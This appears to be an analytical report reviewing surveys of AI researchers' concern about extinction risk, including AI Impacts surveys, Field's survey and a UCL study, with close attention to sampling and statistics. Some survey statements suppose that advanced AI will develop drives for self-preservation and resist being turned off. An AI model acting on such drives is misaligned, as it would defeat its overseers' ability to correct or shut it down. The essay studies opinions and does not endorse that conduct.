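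The reports of new actions are just as hard to interpret. None of the 13 people who had said in their interviews that they might be interested in working on alignment later reported doing anything new at work. All 12 who did report a new action had either said no to alignment research or not answered that question. Gates had tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments. Among the 50 people who answered both this question and the one about the alignment argument, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. Gates suspected that many people thought they were being asked whether alignment would fit into their existing research.

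## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors

Gates found most of the 97 interviewees through two machine learning conferences. AI Impacts surveyed authors at the same conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and added other conferences in later surveys. The questions have mostly stayed the same and as many as 2,778 people have answered a single survey, so the series is a good guide to how worried publishing AI researchers are as a whole. It is much less useful for comparing general AI researchers with application builders, because AI Impacts did not design it for that.

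### How the surveys work

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to people who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports contacting about 4,271 people, roughly half of the previous year's authors, chosen at random, of whom 738 (17%) replied. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, some of which cover a wider range of AI topics, and 15% of those contacted replied.

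The newest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and 2,052 people (10%) answered. The analysis covers 1,580 of them because AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

Each respondent sees only some of the questions, chosen at random. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the broadest version of the extinction question, a quarter got each of the other two, and nobody got more than one. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the effect of wording, since the people who answer each version should otherwise be alike. But it also leaves fewer answers to each version, which makes comparisons between small groups less certain.

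The published HLMI date comes from a calculation. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them. The curve shows how likely that person thinks HLMI is by any given year. AI Impacts then averages everyone's curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI will exist by year *t*, and there are *n* people, the published date is the year *t* in which

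(*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n* = 50%

A group's date for HLMI can differ from its typical respondent's date. Two groups could share a date of 2045 even if everyone in one expects HLMI around then, while the other is split between people who expect it within a decade and people who expect it next century.

### The answers from 2016 to 2024

The table shows the main results. "Full automation" is the forecast year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The last column shows the share of respondents who want society to prioritize AI safety research more.

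| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Extinction or similar, median | Extinction or similar, average | More safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked | Not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% | 72% |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and changed it slightly after improving its code.

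The forecast date for HLMI moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away in 2024. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date for full automation has always been more than 50 years later than the date for HLMI, even though doing every task and doing every occupation sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. Possibly it arises because the questions about full automation first make people think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The gap is several times larger than the eight to ten years that separated AGI conference attendees from the other groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, so comparing the timelines of researchers and builders is useful only if both groups answered the same wording.

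The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when a few people change their answers. The average rose by only about two percentage points. Portfolio reports that, across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, so the median only narrowly reached 10%. In the same year, 26% gave at least 25%.

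Respondents also disagreed widely, which these summary figures don't show. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) recalculated the spread of answers to the broadest question in 2023 and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. So you can infer very little about how worried someone is from the fact that they publish at an AI conference.

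More respondents also consider other risks a serious concern than extinction. In 2024, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents were also divided on a slowdown. Faster AI progress would have made 34% most optimistic about the future, compared with 34% for slower progress and 29% for the current speed.

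The 2024 results are less current than their publication date suggests, because respondents answered almost two years ago, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts also thinks that frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences it takes names from. Many general AI researchers work at these companies, so the sample may be missing some of the people who matter most to the claim.

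### Employer and subfield in the 2022 data

AI Impacts released the anonymised 2022 answers, and an analyst working with Gates used them to compare groups of researchers. The resulting forum post, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, was meant to help recruit safety researchers. It warns that nobody had examined the results rigorously.

Academics were more concerned than industry staff about existential risk, but industry staff were more concerned that humans would be unable to control AI, and they expected HLMI somewhat sooner. Gates's remark that industry respondents were more worried therefore fits the question about control, but not the post's finding on existential risk in general.

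Both findings could be true, because the broad question covers extinction through misuse, such as a terrorist group designing a virus with AI, as well as through loss of control. Suppose academics give misuse a 6% chance of causing extinction and loss of control a 5% chance, while industry staff give them 2% and 7%. Academics would then have the higher total, 11% to 9%, even though industry staff are more worried about loss of control. An engineer who has watched a model fail to follow instructions might see loss of control as the more likely cause of extinction.

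Chance is at least as good an explanation. In the whole 2022 survey, only 149 people answered the broad extinction question, and 162 others answered the one about control. The post compares the shares of academics and industry staff who gave at least 5%. Even if the 149 people had been split equally between the two groups, those shares would have needed to differ by about 16 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. A less even split would have required a larger gap. Because different people answered the two questions, the academics who got one version, or the industry staff who got the other, may also have happened to be unusually worried.

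The post calls both differences significant but describes no formal test. Its charts show standard errors, which are narrower than the usual 95% margins of error. If "significant" means only that the bars for two groups of equal size don't overlap, chance alone could produce such a gap up to about 16% of the time. The post also makes many comparisons, so a few such gaps would be likely even if none of the groups differed.

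The analysis by subfield comes closest to testing the claim. Its "Application" category combines applications, products and data analysis but excludes self-driving cars. Another category combines fairness, trustworthy AI and work on short-term safety. The post's summary draws no conclusion about how worried the subfields were, and the method would not support a firm one. Gates sorted people by hand, very quickly, and the analyst used only the first label for anybody who had several, so someone labelled "reinforcement learning, application" would count only under reinforcement learning. In the 97 interviews, changing the labels reversed the order of deep learning and applications researchers.

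Subfield groups can also be very small. The post includes results for groups with as few as 30 responses. Between two groups of that size, a gap of up to about 25 points in the share who are worried could easily be due to chance.

### Career stage, prior thought and place of study

Researchers with five years of experience or less thought HLMI was riskier than more senior people did. This could be a difference between generations, or people may become less worried as they gain experience. Worried people may also leave research for safety work or other careers. A survey at a single point in time cannot distinguish these explanations. Any comparison between researchers and builders should still take age into account, since a group with many doctoral students might look more worried for that reason alone.

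The people who had thought most about HLMI and its effects on society gave higher probabilities of disaster, and more of them wanted society to prioritise safety research. The pattern was weaker in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts reports that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who had thought about them less.

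This result may explain part of any difference between general AI researchers and application builders. If people who try to build general systems spend more time thinking about what such systems would do, what they read and discuss might make them worry more. But the worry may also have come first, since frightened people have a reason to read more about the subject. The effect doesn't look large in either case, because the median in 2023 was 5% even among people who had barely considered the question. The surveys also do not show whether general AI researchers have thought about it more than builders have.

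Differences by place of study changed between the surveys, which is a reason to be careful with all of these results. In the 2022 data, people who had attended university in North America gave significantly higher probabilities of a bad outcome from HLMI than people who had studied in Europe or Asia. In 2023, with almost four times as many respondents, people who had studied in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the others. The questions may not have been identical, but a difference that changes direction within about a year is unlikely to reflect something lasting about the groups, and the gaps between academia and industry could be just as unstable.

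### What the 2023 survey adds

AI Impacts says that in the larger 2023 sample, academics and industry staff both had a median estimate of at least 5% for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. This does not confirm that either group is much less worried than the other, but the medians could still differ, since one could be 5% and the other 10%.

There is also some indirect evidence about whether worry differs by field of work. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original venues, NeurIPS and ICML, held similar opinions to authors from the venues added in 2023. NeurIPS and ICML concentrate on machine learning methods, while two of the added venues, AAAI and IJCAI, cover more kinds of AI. If people who develop general methods were far more worried than everyone else, the comparison should have shown a difference. However, the added venues also include ICLR, another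 leading machine learning conference, and every venue publishes some applied work, so the comparison could fail to detect a moderate difference between researchers and builders.

AI Impacts compared response rates across groups and reported that most were similar. Women, however, took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They also gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation would make the published figures slightly too low.

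AI Impacts also tried to find out whether people had declined to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they did not want to participate. Only 12 people used it, and two mentioned fears about the effects of such research, including that "long-term" risks would take attention away from "systemic problems". From this and similar evidence, AI Impacts estimates that at most about 10% of non-respondents had a reason of that kind. If all of those people would have put the risk at 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median for 2023 would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%.

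This problem is therefore unlikely to change the overall median much, but it could distort a comparison between groups. If most of the people who object to the survey are application builders, the few who answer will make builders look more worried than they are.

People who are especially interested in AI safety are probably more likely than others to take part in the surveys. AI Impacts thinks they are a small minority of respondents, because only 10.3% called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a particular interest". Even a small minority could distort a comparison between general AI researchers and builders. If half of the researchers surveyed are worried, and a tenth are safety researchers who are all worried, then only 44% of the rest are worried. Counting the safety researchers as general researchers could therefore create a gap of about six points between the two groups.

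### Whether the wording and the sponsor inflate concern

Critics of the series argue that its questions produce alarming answers. The most striking evidence comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss themselves. College graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of almost a million.

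AI Impacts replies that only one study has found an effect of this size, and that it may not apply to people who use probabilities in their work. It also argues that if examples of rare events corrected people's judgement, those who had thought about AI risk for years would have come across such examples and lowered their estimates, but they give somewhat higher ones. This last argument is weak because people who conclude that the risk is tiny have little reason to keep thinking about it, so those who have thought about it for years are partly the ones who stayed worried.

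The series itself contains evidence that wording matters, though the effect is much smaller. In 2023, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI and on average gave 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents asked directly about extinction or similar disempowerment gave an average of 16.2%. The second outcome sounds narrower, so it should be less likely, if anything. Having to make five numbers add up to 100 may lower the first answer, or asking directly about extinction may raise the second.

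Answers to different versions of the extinction question pose a similar puzzle. Extinction through a failure to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI by any route, but respondents in 2023 gave it an average probability of 19.4%, about three points higher. With 661 and 1,321 answers, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019 with different wording, which also got a lower answer. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome among its 296 researchers was 2%. AI Impacts points out that this survey also changed the definition of HLMI, so the two results are hard to compare.

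These results suggest that wording can change the answers by a factor of about two, which is a good reason not to treat 5% or 10% as precise. They don't show that researchers secretly consider the risk negligible. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 25% of respondents in 2022 were willing to answer 0%.

Critics also suspect that AI Impacts, which has ties to people who worry about existential risk, might shape the survey to please its funders or attract like-minded respondents. AI Impacts answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little to gain from pleasing anyone. It also paid respondents roughly $100,000 in total, mainly so that people with no interest in the topic would take part. In 2022 it sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to try to get more replies.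 The initial response rates were 8–9% for every logo, though this was not a careful experiment.

These are good answers to a charge of deliberate bias. They are less convincing about unintended bias, because people who care about extinction will naturally ask more questions about it than others would. Similar response rates for different logos also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied.

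Question wording that inflates answers distorts a comparison between groups only if it inflates one group's answers more than the other's. If the wording adds five points to everyone's answer, the gap between researchers and builders stays the same. The gap could change if, for example, builders have thought less about extinction and are therefore more easily swayed by the wording. AI Impacts could test this with its existing method by checking whether the wording affects one group more than the other.

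### Questions that would separate researchers from builders

The survey asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, but it uses the answers to study how fast each area has progressed. The 2023 data are public, and AI Impacts released a reanalysis with open code in December 2024, so other people could compare areas. However, an area such as computer vision contains both general AI researchers and application builders, so this comparison would not cleanly separate the two groups.

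A better question would be what a person's current work is for. The options could be making AI more capable in general, applying AI to a particular product or problem, reducing risks from AI, and developing theory with no particular system in mind. Respondents should be able to report how they divide their time among these options, since an engineer at a frontier AI company may do several of them in a month. A separate question should cover the type of employer, with frontier AI companies as their own category. Analysts could then compare researchers and builders within the same kind of workplace.

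The sample is large enough to compare application builders with other respondents. Suppose that half of the 1,580 people in the 2024 analysis answered the broadest extinction question, and that 15% of them were application builders. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, the gap between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the 16-point one between AGI conference attendees and the most cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

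AI Impacts would also need to invite builders who never publish. It could find them through software companies or professional associations, for example, and would have to ask them the same questions.

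## A survey that separated safety researchers, academics and industry engineers

Severin Field's survey of 111 people, published in 2025, is far smaller than the AI Impacts surveys, but it reports results separately for safety researchers, academics and industry staff. This makes it useful for comparing safety researchers with other people in AI, but less useful for comparing general AI researchers with application builders, because its industry category includes both.

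### Who took part

Field ran the survey as a summer fellow at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge. He accepted anyone with a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least one year in a relevant job, so his "AI experts" include people near the start of their careers. The academics had the most experience, with a median of about five years. The 10% response rate is an estimate, because Field could calculate a precise rate only for the people who heard about the survey by email.

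Most of the ten safety researchers apparently came from the same fellowship as Field. People in the same programme tend to read the same papers and discuss them together, so ten of them provide less information than ten safety researchers from different organisations would.

People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. Field hoped that separating the groups would partly solve this problem, but an academic who replied because she was worried about AI still counts as an academic. The academics in the survey may therefore be more worried than academics in general.

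### Average answers in each group

Participants rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements include the objections to AI safety that Field found most popular in Gates's interviews. For the three statements below, a higher rating suggests less worry.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
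| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated. Academics were close to neutral, and industry staff were about halfway between neutral and "agree". Industry staff look slightly less worried than academics on this statement and the one about tools, but slightly more worried on the last statement, because they were less inclined to say that AGI is too far away to matter.

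These averages probably cover fewer people than the 10 safety researchers, 73 academics and 18 industry staff who took part. Ratings are whole numbers, so ten people could average 1.5 or 1.6 but not 1.57, while seven could average 1.57 if their ratings added up to 11. The same reasoning gives 14 industry staff, and the published percentages and averages together suggest about 57 academics. These group sizes are inferred, but they are good enough to estimate how much chance could have affected the results.

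Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 1.19 points. The standard error of the gap between two groups, which measures how much that gap would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = 1.19 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For 57 academics and 14 industry staff, the standard error is about 0.36. Their averages on whether risks are overstated differ by only 0.30, so chance could easily explain the gap. If one person in industry had answered "disagree" instead of "agree", the industry average would have fallen by 0.14, almost half the gap.

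The gap between the 7 safety researchers and the 57 academics is 1.70, more than three times its standard error of about 0.48. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This holds even if the safety researchers influenced each other so much that their answers provide only as much information as those of four independent people. The standard error would then be about 0.62, and the gap would still be nearly three times as large.

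With the same standard deviation, none of the gaps on the statement about tools is clearly larger than chance would explain. On whether AGI is too far away, safety researchers clearly differ from academics, by 1.32 points, but academics and industry staff again don't clearly differ from each other.

Much of the large difference between safety researchers and everyone else is probably a selection effect, since someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated is unlikely to apply for a fellowship on reducing them. Counting the safety researchers as academics would by itself widen the gap between academics and industry staff on this statement from 0.30 to 0.49 points.

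### What this means for researchers and builders

The 0.30-point difference between academics and industry staff could still be real. Field would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. With his sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from industry staff being 0.4 points more worried to academics being 1.0 point more worried.

The difference in worry between general AI researchers and application builders is even more uncertain. If general AI researchers make up 60% of the academics and 30% of the industry staff, and the employer itself has no effect on worry, the gap between researchers and builders is the gap between academics and industry staff divided by 0.3. Builders could then be more worried by as much as 1.3 points, or researchers by as much as 3.3, on a scale that spans 4 points. The survey is therefore almost no help in determining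 which group worries more.

Staff at frontier AI companies make the industry category even harder to interpret. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people about AI that improves itself. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff at frontier AI companies were.

The groups also agreed on some points. About 77% of all participants thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and Field reports high agreement among safety researchers, academics and industry staff. Only 17% thought safety work slows progress and wastes time. A majority (57%) thought some current or future AI systems may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, with similar support across the groups.

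The 77% is compatible with the academics' neutral average on whether risks are overstated. A person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and also that engineers should take it seriously, as many people do with nuclear power. A headline based on the 77% would make researchers look much more worried than one based on the 3.27, even though both figures come from the same survey.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

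Field concludes that AI experts fall into two clusters. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to think that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field compares this split with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's contrast between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety.

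These beliefs fit together. The maker of a power drill has to think about faults and careless users, but not about the drill trying to stop people from unplugging it. Someone who expects advanced AI to be like the drill has little reason to fear losing control of it.

However, the clusters explain less about worry than they seem to, because Field defined them partly by worry. He counted "catastrophic risks are overstated" as a tool belief and "researchers should be concerned" as an agent belief. A better test would group people only by their views on AI's goals and whether humans can turn it off, and then check whether those views predict how worried they are.

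It is also unclear whether there are two camps. Answers to the statements would be correlated if people belonged to two separate groups, but also if they were spread along a scale from "tool" to "agent", with most of them somewhere in the middle. The academics' average of 3.09 on the tool statement could come from a group divided between "agree" and "disagree" or from one in which most people are unsure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless adopts the division, describing one group of experts that gives doom a low probability and another that gives it a high one.

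People who see AI as a tool can still be very worried about it, because some of its risks don't require it to have goals of its own. Field asked participants to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not AI that sets out to destroy humanity. Another pointed to slow damage to society, such as fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make war more likely.

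Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.70 points on whether risks are overstated, but by only 0.52 on whether future AIs will be tools. This suggests that views on the nature of AI aren't the main thing dividing the three groups. Safety researchers' average of 2.57 on the tool statement is not far below neutral. With seven people this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with some safety researchers worrying mostly about what people will do with AI.

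Field also asked when people should build AGI. The options included developing more powerful systems as fast as possible and never building AGI. People's answers were closely related to how serious they thought the risk was, one of the strongest correlations in the survey. This doesn't explain much about why people worry, though, because people who think AGI is dangerous naturally want to delay it.

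### Familiarity with safety terms

Participants also said how well they knew several AI safety terms. The last column shows the share who knew each term well or fairly well.

| Term | Meaning | Knew it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% |
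| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Field writes in the study's abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in AI safety. This is a mistake, because 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Field reports elsewhere that 63% were unfamiliar with it, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

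People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation is weak. Familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. There are also 20 possible correlations between the four terms and the five statements that define the clusters, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance.

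The safety researchers alone could have produced this result. Suppose that 78 people answered both questions, that 21% of them knew the term, including all seven safety researchers, and that knowing it made no difference to anyone else's view of the risk. Safety researchers would then make up over 40% of the people who knew the term, and would lower that group's average on "overstated" to about 2.6, compared with 3.3 for everyone else. The correlation would be about −0.24, almost exactly what Field found. The real data may differ, but checking the correlation among academics alone would show whether knowing the term matters outside the safety group.

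The same problem affects another comparison. Only 15% of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. If about 100 people answered, only about 23 knew the term, and up to ten of those could have been safety researchers. The difference was smaller for instrumental convergence. Of those who knew that term, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

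51% of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only about 37% had any familiarity with the term, so at least 14% must have accepted the idea without knowing its usual name. Many of Gates's interviewees likewise accepted the shutdown argument, which expresses the same idea in ordinary words.

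*The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field's survey as showing that experts disagree partly because some have encountered more AI safety thinking than others. That may be true, but here too people may have sought out these ideas because they were already worried. Safety researchers also knew less than the other participants about some machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, which model how variables depend on their neighbours. The survey can't rule out that worried people would worry less if they knew more about machine learning.

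### A randomised reading test

Field also tested whether reading could change people's minds. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a control, that took less than five minutes to read. The texts included an excerpt about alignment by Stuart Russell, an emotional account of AI risk by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an article from the mainstream press. Participants rated the statements before and after reading. Because the texts were assigned at random, this is a better test of what changes people's minds than the comparisons of familiarity.

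Most participants found the texts fairly convincing, and they liked Russell's best. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. But the changes were too small for Field to conclude that any of the texts had an effect. Even the emotional account and the press article, which were very different, led to similar answers.

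Some participants had specific objections to what they read. One complained that the text simply assumed a trend in a set of data points would continue. By the same logic, this person wrote, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far too small for any physical device. People like this understood the argument and thought it was bad, so explaining it again would probably not help.

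Field suggests that people have stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. The test was too small to establish this. Only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two texts would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them to be consistent. If people who disliked a text were more likely to quit the survey, the remaining answers would make that text look more persuasive than it was.

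A longer event had a clearer effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk, discussion and question session with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which lasted about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment and 6 lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge of the arguments as expert, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

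These results suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade, but there was no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the paper. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than people who knew less. This differs from the pattern in Field's survey, perhaps because the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and many newcomers were already worried when they arrived.

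## What 4,260 researchers said worries them most

Field's participants rated statements he had written. A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and also let them describe their fears in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed the answers in a March 2026 paper, which is the best evidence of which dangers researchers think of first.

The team collected 43,325 AI preprints posted since 2020, identified 165,226 authors and invited a random sample of them. It used preprints because researchers in firms and the public sector also post them. Even so, only 23% of the 4,260 people in the analysis worked outside universities and research organisations. Unlike AI Impacts, the team didn't pay participants. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work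 through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions about AGI and jobs may have changed since.

### How the team sorted the answers

The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew written replies from 3,718 people. The team first tried software that groups similar texts automatically, but the results were unhelpful. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and sorted all the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

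These are the eight most common categories, followed by five that concern advanced AI or its safety:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
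| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk, which puts it sixteenth on the full list, but this ranking depends on how the coders defined the categories. They filed an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, and "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. The last five categories in the table add up to 12.0%, which is more than the share for malicious use. Their true combined share may be lower, because some answers fell into more than one category.

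Combining other categories has the same effect. Malicious use and misuse together total up to 20.5%, and they are hard to tell apart. One answer filed under misuse warned about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. However the categories are combined, at least 88% of the answers were about something other than advanced AI and its safety.

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about what people do with it.

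Some of the answers express no fear of AI. One respondent, in the hype category, complained that people either exaggerate what AI can do or treat it as evil, as if they lived in a science fiction film. Another, in the public understanding category, worried that people don't realise current AI is "not intelligent". A further 1.0% of answers were about AI progress slowing down. A person's greatest worry about AI can therefore come from thinking it is much weaker than its reputation or from wanting more of it sooner.

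### Greatest worries and serious worries

In an article, Karanam asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't establish that, because people who name one worry may also have another serious one.

Other answers in the same survey show that the open question can greatly undercount concern about a risk. Tech Brew reports that 77% of respondents selected misinformation and fake news from a list of AI's possible harms, about nine times the share who named misinformation as their greatest worry. For the use of personal data without consent, the figure was 65%, about 16 times the 4.0% who named privacy. These ratios differ too much for us to estimate how many researchers take existential risk seriously by multiplying the 3.4% by a fixed number.

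Researchers express much more concern when asked directly. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 46% of respondents said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than three-quarters of the participants in Field's survey agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These questions have the opposite weakness, because they name the danger and respondents only have to agree. The share of researchers who would raise the danger unprompted and also call it serious is probably well above 3.4% and below 46%.

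Some respondents said explicitly that they did not share the second worry. One who feared what criminals, armies and greedy companies would do with AI added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". The team could have measured how common this view is by asking people to rate existential risk after they named their greatest worry.

The 3% is also easy to confuse with the 5% in headlines about the 2023 AI Impacts survey. According to Scientific American, those headlines were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is the probability that a typical respondent gave, while the 3% is a share of respondents. Even if every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5%, only 3% of them might call it their greatest worry.

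Asking for only one worry also makes differences between groups harder to detect. Suppose that 30% of general AI researchers and 15% of application builders seriously fear extinction, and that one in ten of them in each group names it as their one worry. Then 3.0% of the researchers and 1.5% of the builders would name extinction in the open question, and a 15-point gap would shrink to 1.5 points.

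### Academia and firms

Karanam reports that a similar share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk, but doesn't give a percentage for each. If people in each sector were equally likely to answer the question, at most about 855 of the 3,718 answers came from firms. With groups of that size, the gap between academics and those at firms would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

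A margin of error of 1.4 points is large compared with a share of 3.4%. Suppose that 5% of general AI researchers and 1% of builders name existential risk. If 60% of the academics and 30% of the firm staff are general AI researchers, then 3.4% of academics and 2.2% of firm staff would name it. That 1.2-point gap is within the margin of error, even though general AI researchers in this example are five times as likely as builders to name existential risk.

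People in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, which is some evidence that they are less alarmed than academics. But the question was about the public's worry, not their own, and someone who finds talk of extinction overblown might also think people worry too little about fraud. Similar shares in every sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

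Firm staff also named hype more often than academics did (7% against 4%), as well as jobs (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named the environment, which 2% of academics did. The difference on jobs could be due to chance. The team made up to 255 comparisons (51 categories against five characteristics of respondents), and about 13 of those would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. The difference on hype is more convincing. O'Donovan and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.00002, though they print the same value for two other comparisons, so one of them may be a mistake.

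Working closely with AI products might make people more aware of false promises about those products. Company staff may also hear more of those promises from their own sales departments. Neither explanation is a reason for them to be more or less afraid of what a much more capable system could do.

### Believing that AGI is inevitable

About half of respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey question gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 300 years could agree.

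Opinions on this question were more closely related to people's worries than their employer was:

| Greatest worry | Thinks AGI is inevitable | Thinks it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues label the first comparison "existential risk/alignment", but the numbers fit existential risk alone. Existential risk and alignment together account for up to 7.4% of all answers. If the comparison covered both, about 18% of the people who neither agreed nor disagreed would have had to name one or the other to reach that total, far more than in either group with a firm opinion.

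Unsurprisingly, people who don't expect AGI rarely fear that it will kill them. But respondents who think AGI is inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, according to Tech Brew, more likely to say that its benefits outweigh its risks. In the whole sample, 29% wanted the fastest possible development and about 40% disagreed.

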